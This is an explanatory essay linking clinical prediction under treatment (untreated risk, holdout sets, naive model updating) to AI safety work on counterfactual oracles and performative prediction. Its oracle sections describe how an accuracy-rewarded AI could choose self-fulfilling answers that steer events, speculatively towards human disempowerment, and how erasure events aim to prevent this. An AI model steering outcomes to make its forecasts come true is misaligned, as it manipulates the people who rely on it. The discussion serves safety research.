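# What counterfactual clinical risk prediction teaches about AI predictors that ignore their own influence

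## What do untreated-risk models and influence-ignoring AI predictors have in common?

A clinical risk model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and smoking history, to estimate the probability that the patient will suffer some event within a set time. Doctors in UK primary care use QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, when deciding whether to offer preventive statins. Suppose the model gives a man of 60 a risk of 20%. He takes the statin his doctor prescribes and has no heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. He might have avoided both without the statin, or the forecast may have led to the treatment that prevented one.

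AI forecasts can have the same kind of effect. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted AI system that people consult about the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices go up, and the reverse happens if it forecasts a fall.

The man's doctor wanted to know his *untreated risk*, the probability of the event if he received no treatment, but the model's developers had records of patients whom other doctors were treating all along. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment* that the developers of QRISK3 ignored statins that patients began during follow-up, so a person can appear to be at low risk because similar people later went on the drug. Some AI safety researchers want a predictor that forecasts the world as it would be if nobody acted on the forecast. They face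 a similar problem, because once people rely on such a system, many of the recorded outcomes will be ones that its forecasts helped to bring about. If the two problems share a structure, AI researchers can borrow medical statisticians' methods and learn from what they know about how those methods fail.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

Both cases are examples of *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about because people act on it. Perdomo and colleagues coined the term in 2020, according to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025). A prediction is self-defeating when the response makes the predicted event less likely, and self-fulfilling when the response makes it more likely. The definition in a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), covers both predictions that become inaccurate and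 predictions that bring themselves about.

Fybish and Susnjak give hospital examples of both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions, so the distinction is not one between medicine and finance. One model estimates the chance that a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge; a high score prompts follow-up care, and the patient stays at home. Another estimates the chance of death, and a high score can lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

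The self-defeating prediction looks wrong afterwards and the self-fulfilling one looks right, but neither outcome shows what would have happened if nobody had acted on the prediction. If a hundred patients each have an untreated risk of 20% and all take a drug that cuts that risk by a quarter, on average fifteen will have the event instead of twenty. About eighty-five will stay well, but nobody can tell from the records which five or so would have had the event without the drug. Similarly, an investor who reads a forecast of 110 and then sees a price of 110 cannot tell from the price whether the share would have stayed at 100 without the forecast.

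Long before machine learning, social scientists argued about whether a public forecast can be correct when people react to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate from the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 doubted that public forecasts of social events could be correct at all, to two replies in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered the rule that takes each number a forecaster might announce to the number that would then come about. If that rule is continuous and stays within a bounded range, a theorem of topology guarantees at least one *fixed point*, a prediction that comes true once it is public and people have acted on it. A doctor who asks about untreated risk instead wants the number that would hold if nobody responded.

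### Notation

Let X be the features of a case, such as a patient's age and smoking history or a company's accounts. A model computes a prediction from X. Let D = 1 if someone shows the prediction to its reader and D = 0 if they withhold it. Let A be the action that may follow (a treatment or a trade) and Y the outcome.

The causal chain runs from the prediction to the reader, then to the action and the outcome. X also affects both the action and the outcome directly, since a doctor may treat a heavy smoker without consulting any score, and smoking damages the arteries whether or not anyone computes a risk. In this simple picture, the prediction does not affect X. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of heart disease, where a prediction can change a patient's treatment and behaviour, and therefore the chance of disease, but not how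 much the patient has smoked in the past. In credit scoring, the prediction can affect X, because customers may rearrange their finances to get a better score. Even in medicine, the simple picture holds only for one forecast at a time, since a statin prescribed today lowers the cholesterol reading used in next year's score.

Each case has two *potential outcomes*. Y(0) is the outcome that would occur with the prediction withheld, and Y(1) is the outcome that would occur with the prediction shown. Only one of them ever happens:

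Y = D · Y(1) + (1 − D) · Y(0)

When D = 1, the recorded outcome is Y(1), and no further data on that case will reveal Y(0). A forecast of Y(0) is an *uninfluenced forecast*, a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Because one potential outcome is always missing, such a forecast needs assumptions that ordinary forecasting does not. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) makes this point about predictions under hypothetical interventions in general, and relates the extra assumptions to those of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions.

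The outcome can depend on which number the reader sees, but the notation Y(1) doesn't show this. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, therefore write E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)] for the expected outcome in a case with features x when someone sets the prediction to ŷ. The "do" distinguishes intervening to set the prediction from merely observing it.

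*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a numerical example using a toy market. If nobody sees the forecast, each company earns a baseline profit. If the public sees it, the company earns 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a baseline of 6, Y(0), the profit when nobody sees the forecast, is 6. Publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so a perfect forecast of Y(0) is too low once published. Publishing a forecast of 10.5 gives a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, which is the fixed point. Someone who asks what this company will earn could reasonably mean 6, 7.8 or 10.5.

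People can also act without seeing a prediction. A doctor who sees no score may still prescribe the statin, so Y(0) is the patient's outcome under usual care without the score. This can differ from their outcome without the drug.

### Oracles, and why they might ignore their own influence

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke present it as a way to restrain a potentially dangerous AI by leaving it no other means of affecting the world. They also note the weakness of this idea, that answers themselves affect the world. Even perfect confinement does not help if people outside do what the AI's answers lead them to do.

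Rubi and Johannes argue that rewarding an oracle for accuracy, measured against what actually happens, gives it an incentive to choose answers that make the world easier to predict. In their stock market example, a predicted rise or a predicted fall would come true once announced, so something in the system other than accuracy must determine which one the oracle predicts. Heitzig has a similar example, in which a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. An announced probability of 10% would prove accurate, as would 90% and, more precariously, 80%. The oracle's choice among these answers determines the founder's prospects, but her question gives no basis for that choice.

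Rubi and Johannes describe a much more extreme version of this worry, in which an oracle steers towards a world where humans are dead or controlled by a hostile AI, because such a world might be very predictable. That outcome is speculative and requires an extremely capable system, while the founder's problem requires only that people believe the forecast.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want its answers to be self-defeating. Similarly, a doctor who predicts a heart attack hopes that it will not occur. Rewarding an AI predictor when its predictions come true works against this goal.

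Rubi and Johannes call a predictor *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its outputs when choosing them. Such a predictor treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has only one valid answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose approximating this with a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering AI that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. These *erasure events* happen at random, and an automatic system then scores the hidden answer against what happens.

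Some people who work on such systems don't want the unread forecast, which describes what would happen if no one read it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training gives it no stake in what its predictions cause, but which still forecasts the effects of its own published answers. Under this proposal, a published price forecast should match how the market moves in response to it. Heitzig objects to the unread forecast because its readers are no longer in the world it describes. The unread forecast is therefore one of several targets in AI safety, though it is the one most like untreated risk.

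Whichever target they choose, designers who reward accuracy need a *proper scoring rule*, an accuracy score whose expected value is highest when the predictor reports its true expectation. Squared error, used as a penalty, is one such rule. Suppose a predictor's true probability for a heart attack is 0.2, and let the outcome be 1 if the attack happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 for a report of 0.2, compared with 0.20 for a report of 0 and 0.25 for a report of 0.5, so the predictor does best by reporting its true probability. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between report and outcome, a report of 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.32 and a report of 0 only 0.20, so the predictor does best by reporting no risk. Properness assumes, however, that the report does not affect the outcome. In the toy market, publishing the uninfluenced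 value of 6 gives an error of 1.8, while publishing the fixed point of 10.5 gives no error, so squared error on published forecasts favours the fixed point.

### Three correspondences between two literatures

Medical statisticians and AI safety researchers have arrived at remedies that look alike. Three points of likeness need testing:

- **Random withholding.** Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss *holdout sets*, groups of patients whose scores the health service withholds so that developers can safely retrain the model on their outcomes. An erasure event does something similar to an oracle's answer. If chance does the choosing, both procedures set D = 0 at random and collect examples of Y(0).
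- **Positivity.** This is the condition that, for every kind of case, the situation to be predicted has a chance greater than zero of occurring in the data. For withheld predictions it says that P(D = 0 | X = x) > 0 for every x of interest. If doctors treat every patient above a certain risk, the data contain no untreated patients of that kind. If the operators of an oracle insist on reading every answer about an impending war, the data contain no unread forecasts of wars.
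- **Confounding.** This is the distortion that arises when whatever decides who gets treatment, or which forecasts go unread, also affects the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model from New Zealand that gives a certain woman an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The drug is probably not to blame; past hypertension, which the model leaves out, is a likely reason both for the prescription and for the higher risk. The proposed counterpart in AI is influence that leaks into supposedly uninfluenced data, for instance when a second oracle answers the question whose first answer nobody read.

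The analogy seems weakest for confounding. A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, whereas a second oracle adds another route by which forecasts affect the outcome. A statistical remedy for one may not work for the other.

The two groups of researchers seem to have worked largely separately. Van Geloven and colleagues cite no work on AI oracles or AI safety, and Bengio and colleagues cite none on clinical risk prediction. The only work both cite is Judea Pearl's textbook *Causality*, in different editions. Their limited contact is through research on performative prediction. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2020 paper that named the field, and Chislett and colleagues use the term for their own problem. Fybish and Susnjak come closest to connecting the two groups. They cite both the clinical work on holdout sets and a paper by Rubi Hudson on scoring rules for competing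 AI forecasters, but not the counterfactual oracle. These are only a few reference lists, so someone may have made the connection elsewhere, but prominent recent work on each side proceeds without it.

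## Which uninfluenced world is the prediction about?

Medical statisticians call the exact quantity a model should estimate its *estimand*, and they urge developers to state it before choosing a method. A question such as "What is my risk?" can have several correct answers. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from kidney medicine. A 50-year-old patient with kidney failure is about to start haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, and asks about the chance of dying within ten years. If nobody ever received a transplant, the answer would be 59–62%. With transplants as available as in recent years, it is 43%. The chance of dying before receiving a transplant is 34%, and the chance of being alive after ten years without having had one is 5%.

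All these numbers come from the same 2,045 Dutch patients and the same two predictors, age and type of dialysis. They differ because each calculation handles transplants differently.

### Four ways to handle later treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues call the target of a prediction model a *predictimand*, a blend of "prediction" and "estimand". They adapted the idea from ICH E9(R1), a 2019 guideline on drug trials that regulators in Europe, the United States and China use. They are concerned with treatment that starts after the prediction, which Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) call "treatment drop-in". If a patient already takes a drug when the model makes its prediction, the developer can include the drug as a predictor, but nobody knows at that point who will start the drug later.

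Let T be the time until the event, V the time until treatment starts, h the horizon (ten years, say) and X the patient's features at the time of the prediction. There are four options:

- "Ignore treatment": P(T ≤ h | X). Every event before the horizon counts, whether or not the patient has started treatment. The result is the risk under the treatment practice of the time and place that the data come from. QRISK3 has this target, and so does the 43% for the kidney patient.
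- "Composite": P(min(T, V) ≤ h | X). Starting treatment counts as an event too. This can make sense when treatment is a sign of the bad outcome, as when surgeons reopen a coronary artery just in time to prevent a heart attack. For the kidney patient it is 95%, the complement of the 5%.
- "While untreated": P(T ≤ h, T < V | X). An event counts only if it comes before treatment, as with deaths on a transplant waiting list. This is the 34%.
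- "Hypothetical": P(T^(v=∞) ≤ h | X). The superscript means that treatment never starts, so T is the time to the event in a world without the treatment. This is untreated risk, the 59–62%.

The trial guideline's fifth strategy covers only people who would never start the extra treatment, whichever trial group they were in. Van Geloven and colleagues left it out because it has no immediate counterpart in prediction.

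The kidney patient's numbers come from separate models, so they fit together only roughly. If 95% of such patients die or receive a transplant within ten years and 34% die first, about 61% receive a transplant. Since 43% die in all, about 9% die after a transplant. Untreated risk can't be found by counting recorded deaths, because it includes deaths that transplanted patients would have suffered without their new kidneys. To estimate it, statisticians need assumptions about why some patients received transplants and others did not. The range of 59–62% comes from four estimation methods.

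Estimating the other three risks within the original data requires no such assumptions, but the estimates hold for a new patient only if doctors treat similar people as they did when the data were collected. Untreated risk does not depend on treatment practice in this way, so a sound estimate of it is easier to apply elsewhere.

Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that the trial guideline's "while on treatment" strategy, on which "while untreated" is based, describes what to do with the data but does not specify the estimand. This objection seems weaker for predictions than for treatment effects. The chance of dying before a transplant arrives is a well-defined probability, and a patient on a waiting list may well want to know it.

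Their objection to some "hypothetical" strategies carries over better. They argue that nobody can validly estimate, under reasonable assumptions, the effects of interventions that could never happen, such as withholding rescue medication from patients who need it. People do go ten years without a statin, but few doctors would withhold all treatment however ill a patient became, so there is little evidence to support a forecast of what would happen if they did.

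Even "untreated" can mean more than one thing. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Based Decision Making*, point out that doctors and patients rarely make a treatment decision only once, and may repeat, defer or reconsider it. A man's risk if he refuses a statin today but may accept one next year differs from his risk if he never takes one.

### How often developers leave the estimand unclear

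*The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 papers with prognostic models for Covid-19, all published by 5 May 2020. Prosepe's doctoral thesis, *Predicting time-to-event outcomes under different intervention strategies* (2025), reports from this review that 64% of the papers recommended their model for decision-making although the methods did not support that use. A further 21% of the models had no clearly defined estimand.

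In 21 of the 33 papers, the developers recommended their model for decisions about starting treatment but had not estimated a risk that could inform such decisions. Four of these papers counted treatment as part of the outcome, five mentioned treatment but did not account for it, and twelve did not mention later treatment at all. In seven more papers, it was unclear which risk the model estimated. In the remaining five, the analysis matched the stated aim, and all five predicted a composite outcome. Prosepe and colleagues found no paper that estimated untreated risk.

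These percentages describe papers from the first months of a pandemic, when researchers were working in a hurry. Prosepe's thesis concludes from them that such mismatches remain "common practice", but 33 early Covid-19 papers can't establish that. Other fields provide some support. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss 16 models that predict death on dialysis. The developers of five ended each patient's follow-up at transplantation, and so implicitly aimed at untreated risk, but none explained what this meant for the interpretation. Another five papers did not say how they had handled transplants. *The risks of risk assessment*, also by van Geloven and colleagues, describes a review of 58 studies of patients on heart-lung bypass machines. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, yet 11 aimed primarily to help doctors decide whether to start it.

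Stating the estimand does not guarantee a good estimate of it. Prosepe and colleagues used Dutch records of 22,251 hospital patients to estimate the risk that a 75-year-old man with Covid-19 and two other medical conditions would die within 28 days. With intensive care as the treatment, the composite risk was 46%, the "ignore treatment" risk 40%, the "hypothetical" risk 39% and the "while untreated" risk 33%. If intensive care saves lives, the hypothetical risk, which is for a world without it, should be higher than the 40% risk in the real world, so 39% is too low. They blame missing data, including breathing rate and blood oxygen, which could affect both admission to intensive care and survival. They could spot the error because they had stated what the 39% was supposed to measure.

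### Untreated risk and score-withheld risk

The four predictimands concern treatment, but an AI researcher who wants an uninfluenced forecast is concerned with the prediction itself. Removing a prediction differs from removing a treatment, as an example with round numbers shows.

Suppose that patients with certain features have a 40% risk of a heart attack if untreated, and that a drug halves this to 20%. If a proportion p of them take the drug, and chance decides which ones, the risk in the whole group is

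40% × (1 − p) + 20% × p = 40% − 20% × p.

If nobody takes the drug, p is 0 and the risk is 40%, which is the untreated risk. Suppose that doctors who don't see the score treat half of these patients, because of blood pressure, family history or the patients' wishes. The risk is then 30%. This is the *score-withheld risk*, the probability of the event under usual care when nobody sees the model's score. If doctors do see the score, they are alarmed and treat 90% of the patients, and the risk falls to 22%.

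Van Geloven and colleagues would call the 40% the "hypothetical" risk. They would call both the 30% and the 22% "ignore treatment" risks, under two different treatment practices. A developer who claims to predict the risk "under current care" therefore has to say whether current care includes using the score.

*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction explicit by defining "no-model care" as a target separate from four kinds of model-guided care. No-model care is the same as usual care only while usual care does not use the model. After a hospital introduces a model, its records may mix patients whose doctors considered the score with patients whose doctors did not. If doctors in the example consider the score for 60% of patients, they treat 74% overall (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%), and the recorded risk is 25.2%. This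 differs from the untreated risk, the score-withheld risk and the risk with the score in full use. It may not even be possible to separate the two groups in the records, since a log showing that a score appeared on a screen does not establish that the doctor considered it.

The score-withheld risk also changes when medical practice does. If the drug becomes cheaper and doctors start giving it to 80% of these patients without consulting any score, the score-withheld risk drops from 30% to 24%, while the untreated risk stays at 40%.

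### What a holdout set recovers

Suppose the health service withholds the scores of 1,000 of these patients, chosen at random. Their doctors treat 500 of them, of whom 100 have a heart attack. Of the 500 untreated patients, 200 have one. A model trained on this holdout set will learn a risk of 300 in 1,000, or 30%. A larger holdout set would make that estimate more precise, but would bring it no closer to 40%, the risk among the untreated patients.

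This is what the designers of holdout sets intend. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) aims to estimate f(x), the risk when no score is in place, rather than g(x), the risk when doctors use one. Its main example is ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. Women in the holdout set would receive no ASPRE score, but their doctors would still give them the best care available without it, which for some women includes aspirin.

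Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject using patients whose records show no intervention as a way to avoid withholding any scores, because f(x) is the risk under normal care without a score, and patients without a score may still get aspirin. In the heart attack example, doctors who see the scores leave 100 of every 1,000 patients untreated. If those 100 were chosen at random, about 40 would have a heart attack. That is a fair estimate of the untreated risk of 40%, but it is 10 percentage points higher than the score-withheld risk of 30%.

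In practice, the untreated patients are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose the patients are alike on the model's features but fall into two equal groups, with untreated risks of 60% and 20%. A doctor who examines them may be able to tell the groups apart. If all 100 untreated patients come from the lower-risk group, about 20 will have a heart attack, and that 20% rate matches neither target.

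The same hidden groups make it difficult to estimate untreated risk from a holdout set. Suppose doctors who see no score still treat half of the patients, but choose the half with the 60% risk. The drug halves that risk to 30%, the other half stay at 20%, and the overall risk in the holdout set is 25%. This is still the correct score-withheld risk for these doctors, because random withholding captures whatever they do without the score. But the rate among the untreated patients in the holdout set is 20%, half the true untreated risk of 40%. Withholding scores at random makes patients with and without scores comparable, but not treated and untreated patients.

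Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do accept one kind of natural holdout set, the patients of any doctors who choose not to use ASPRE, provided that both the patients and the doctors are typical. These patients qualify, whatever treatment they received, because their doctors had no score to act on.

The two targets are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worry that the existing ASPRE score may already have the problem they describe, because some women in its original data may have taken aspirin after doctors became concerned about them. If those doctors had no score, however, the women's outcomes are exactly what f(x) describes, and the aspirin is a flaw only if the target is the untreated risk.

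In the notation of the previous section, where D = 0 means that nobody sees the prediction and A is the action that may follow, the two targets for a patient with features x are

score-withheld risk = E[Y | X = x, do(D = 0)]

untreated risk = E[Y | X = x, do(A = 0)].

If we set D to 0, the doctor still decides A. The two risks are equal if no patient would receive the treatment without a score, or if the treatment has no effect. A new drug that doctors prescribe only to patients with a high score would meet the first condition. Statins and aspirin do not, because doctors prescribed both long before these scores existed.

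### Four worlds for an oracle

Designers of AI oracles face a similar choice. Rubi and Johannes discuss several worlds that an oracle could forecast to leave out its own influence. These worlds differ in how closely they resemble the real one and in whether anyone can collect data from them.

In the original proposal, the oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads *this* answer but everything else stays the same. People still have the oracle's earlier answers, their own judgement and any other forecasts they can find. Operators can produce data from this world through erasure events on a small share of questions. Rubi and Johannes note that training on this data may give different results from training on old records, because the hidden answers concern questions on which an answer would normally have influenced events. The procedure is slow and expensive, since most answers contribute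 nothing to training. Another practical weakness is that people who want an answer may ask again.

The oracle could instead forecast a world in which *this oracle does not exist*. This removes all of its answers, past and present. Records from before its launch come from such a world, but the longer people rely on the oracle, the less those records resemble the present. A place without access to the oracle might supply newer data, if its people did not hear the answers from elsewhere. Rubi and Johannes add that people in a world without the oracle would have a reason to build one and ask it the same question, so the forecast would have to account for that second oracle's answer.

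To block this, designers could ask about a world in which *no oracle can exist*. Rubi and Johannes describe this world as fundamentally different from ours, and it is hard to define. Many existing systems make predictions, and some already make their predictions come true. People can do this without machines, as when investors inflate a bubble by expecting prices to rise. Any line between an oracle and an ordinary forecasting tool would therefore be somewhat arbitrary. There are also no data to train on, because nobody can arrange for a random share of questions to resolve in a world where oracles are impossible.

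In the last of these worlds, *a simple fixed predictor answers instead*. People who ask a question still receive a number, but it comes from a cruder system with a fixed set of probabilities. Because they get an answer, they have less reason to look for another oracle, and Rubi and Johannes think the resulting world would be close to ours. Operators could presumably collect data by publishing the simple predictor's number on random occasions and scoring the oracle's hidden number against the outcome.

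But the simple predictor also has an influence. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, a company with a baseline profit of 6 earns 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast the public sees. If the simple predictor forecasts 5, the company earns 7.2, and if it forecasts 8, the company earns 9. The oracle should then forecast 7.2 in the first case and 9 in the second, although the company would earn 6 if the public saw no forecast. The correct answer therefore depends on which simple predictor the designers choose, and Rubi and Johannes warn against letting the oracle influence that choice.

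Three of the four worlds have a reasonable counterpart in medicine.

| World that the oracle forecasts | Can anyone produce data from it? | Distance from our world | Clinical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| This answer is unread | Yes, by hiding answers at random | Small: one answer is missing | A patient whose score the health service withholds |
| This oracle does not exist | Partly: from before its launch, or from places without it | Grows as people come to rely on the oracle | A hospital that has never used the score |
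| No oracle can exist | No | Very large | None |
| A simple fixed predictor answers instead | Probably, by substituting its answers at random | Small, but depends on what it predicts | A patient with a placeholder score |

Doctors might learn how a score behaves and apply what they have learned to patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not regard this as a serious concern, but they suggest that in some settings the health service could give patients in the holdout set placeholder scores that use no data, such as scores from expert opinion alone, without telling doctors which scores are placeholders. This changes the estimand, as in the toy market. If the placeholder scores lead doctors to treat 70% of the patients in the heart attack example, the holdout set will show a risk of 26% instead of 30%.

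The closest clinical idea to a world where no oracle can exist is the "hypothetical" strategy, in which van Geloven and colleagues imagine a world without a certain treatment. They note that patients who knew no treatment was available might live more carefully, which would change their risk. Imagining a world without oracles raises a similar difficulty, but it means removing every forecaster rather than a treatment. Statisticians can also learn about a world without statins from individuals who happen not to take them. They could learn much less about a world in which oracles are impossible from a person who does not consult one but lives among people who do.

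### What an erasure event withholds

People still act in all four of these worlds. An erasure event, like withholding a patient's score, removes only the prediction and leaves everyone free to act on whatever else they know. It therefore reveals untreated risk no better than a holdout set does.

Suppose a city's health officials ask an oracle how many people will catch a new disease this winter. Without vaccination there would be 40,000 cases. If the oracle's answer stays hidden, the officials vaccinate half the city on the advice of their own doctors, and there are 30,000 cases. If they read the answer, they vaccinate 90% of the city, and there are 22,000. An oracle that learns from erasure events will learn to answer 30,000, which is the correct forecast of what happens without the oracle's influence. An official who takes it as the number of cases without a vaccination campaign will underestimate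 that number by a quarter. To collect direct data on cases without vaccination, the city would have to cancel its campaign in some randomly chosen winters, because the campaign still runs when the oracle's answer is hidden.

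## What goes wrong when a predictor is trained or judged on outcomes it has influenced?

Once doctors use a score, most new records describe patients whose doctors have seen it. Developers retrain the model on these records, and hospitals use them to check that it still works. If the score changes what doctors do, the records can mislead both groups.

### Retraining on treated patients

The patients in the earlier example have a 40% risk of a heart attack if untreated, and the drug halves it. Suppose now that doctors never prescribe the drug without a score, so the untreated risk and the score-withheld risk are both 40%. A new guideline tells doctors to treat every patient with a score of 30% or more, and nobody else.

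1. The developers train the first model on records from before the guideline, when nobody took the drug. It gives these patients a risk of 40%.
2. Doctors treat all of them, and 20% have a heart attack.
3. The developers retrain the model on the new records. It now gives similar patients a risk of 20%.
4. Doctors treat none of them, and 40% have a heart attack.
5. The developers retrain the model again. It gives a risk of 40%, and the cycle starts over.

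Each model fits its training data perfectly, but its predictions for the next patients are off by 20 percentage points. Over a full cycle, 30% of patients have a heart attack. If the developers had never updated the first model, 20% would have had one.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls this practice "naive updating" and compares it to flu vaccination. A risk assessment in an unvaccinated population leads to mass vaccination. When the risk is assessed again, flu is so rare that vaccination seems unnecessary. The error can also affect a single input variable. If a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, doctors may take patients off it. A new model trained on the patients' old prescriptions and later admissions will then underestimate the drug's danger.

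Liley and colleagues prove a general result about repeated naive updating. They divide time into periods, such as years. In each period doctors see the current score and act on it, and the developers then fit a new score to the features recorded before the doctors acted and the outcomes recorded afterwards. The main assumptions are:

- Each period brings new patients from the same population, and the developers use only the latest period's records.
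- The causes of the outcome, and the way doctors respond to a given score, stay the same.
- A higher score leads to a larger intervention, and a larger intervention lowers the risk.
- The doctors' response and the patients' risk both change smoothly, without jumps.
- Each new score is exactly right about the period that supplied its training data.

For patients with given features, each score then depends only on the one before it: new score = h(old score). The function h decreases because a higher score leads to more treatment and so to fewer events. It has one fixed point, a score that is still accurate after doctors have acted on it. If the slope of h at that point is steeper than −1, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless the first score is the fixed point. If the response is gentle enough to keep the slope safely between −1 and 0 over the whole range of scores, the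 scores converge to the fixed point.

Suppose that doctors in the heart attack example respond mildly to the score, treating a proportion of patients equal to twice the score, so that a score of 20% leads them to treat 40% of patients. The next score is then 40% − 0.4 × the old score. Starting from 40%, the scores go to 24%, 30.4%, 27.8% and 28.9%, and settle at about 28.6%. Now suppose that doctors treat nobody at a score of 25% or less, everybody at 35% or more, and a steadily rising proportion in between. In the middle range, the next score is 90% − 2 × the old score. A score of 30% would be accurate, but a first score of 31% leads to 28%, 34%, 22%, 40% and 20%, after which the scores alternate between 40% and 20%.

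The theorem doesn't cover the guideline with a 30% threshold because the doctors' response changes abruptly at that threshold. The guideline has no fixed point, since any score of 30% or more leads to a risk of 20% and any lower score leads to a risk of 40%.

Pooling the records from all periods would stop the wide swings but not remove the bias. With groups of equal size and the 30% threshold, the pooled estimate falls from 40% to 30% and then stays close to 30%, while doctors treat roughly every other group. Liley and colleagues leave open how pooled data behave in general.

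A score that has converged can still be a poor estimate of untreated risk. The 28.6% in the gentle example is the risk when doctors treat about 57% of patients, and a patient who reads it as the risk without the drug will be badly misled. In a similar example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a person with an untreated risk of 50% and a treated risk of 10% might receive a stable score of 30%, which prompts a milder intervention than a 50% risk would justify.

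A stable score may not be the best way to allocate limited treatment either. In a constructed example with one high-risk and one low-risk group, Liley and colleagues find that 42.8% of people have the event under the stable score, compared with 42.3% when the same total amount of intervention all goes to the high-risk group. The difference is small, but it shows that convergence does not guarantee the best outcome. They accept naive updating when nobody acts on the score, or when the only aim is to correctly predict what happens after people have acted on it.

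*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls that second aim "performative stability" and gives conditions under which retraining converges to a stable point. Roughly, the data must respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that developers can sometimes use the retraining itself to separate out the model's influence on outcomes. He assumes that the average outcome is a stable part, which does not depend on the model, plus a constant β times the prediction. Two retraining steps are then enough to find both the stable part and β. In the gentle example, the first three scores are 40%, 24% and 30.4%. The score changes by −16 points and then by +6.4, so β = 6.4 / −16 = −0.4. The stable part is 24% + 0.4 × 40% = 40%, which is the untreated risk.

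This works only if the response has that form. Under the 30% threshold, the scores are 40%, 20% and 40%, and the same calculation gives a β of −1 and a stable part of 60%, well above the true 40%. Hardt also notes that the calculation fails if the environment or the strength of the response changes between rounds, unless the developers know something about how it changes. In a hospital, new drugs and guidelines can change both.

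A better statistical method can also produce a less accurate model once doctors have acted on the old model's predictions. Liley and colleagues simulate a crude first model that gives every patient one of two risks and is off from the true risk by 12.4 percentage points on average. They then replace it with a model built using a more suitable method, whose average error would be 5.6 points if nobody had intervened. After doctors have acted on the crude model, the new model's average error is 19.7 points. A hospital that compared the two could conclude that the old method was better and keep it.

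These are small constructed examples, but a simulation based on hospital records suggests the same problem. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) uses 130,000 critical care admissions to examine how models affect the data that later models learn from. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the proportion of survivors it correctly left unflagged) after a single retraining, according to a summary in I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians.

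### When a useful model looks worse

A hospital that never retrains its model still has to decide whether to keep using it. The usual check compares the model's alerts with what happened to the patients, but doctors who respond well to an alert prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without the model, 100 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would have had the event. The model's *positive predictive value*, the proportion of flagged patients who have the event, is therefore 50%. Its *sensitivity*, the proportion of events that it flags, is 100 out of 140, or 71%. Doctors now act on the alerts and prevent 60 events. The records show 40 events in each group, so the positive predictive value appears to be 20% and the sensitivity 50%. If the doctors had prevented all 100 events among the flagged patients, both would appear to be zero.

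Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrate this with a published model based on electronic health records. They kept the model unchanged and altered the records. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they relabelled the patient as "treated" with some probability. If a relabelled patient had suffered the event, they deleted the event with a second probability, which represented how well the treatment worked.

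They measured the model's apparent performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. It can fall below 0.5 because doctors prevent events in the patients the model flagged, so most of the remaining events occur in patients with low scores.

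In a second simulation, Ansari and colleagues created 1,000,000 patients and randomly assigned each to one of 100 clinicians, who differed in how readily they used the model's alerts. They ran it 100 times, giving the alerts more weight each time. The model's true performance stayed constant. When the probability of intervention had risen by 0.16, the recorded sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the recorded positive predictive value about 65% too low. At that level of bias, a true sensitivity of 70% would appear as 42%, and a true positive predictive value of 50% as about 18%.

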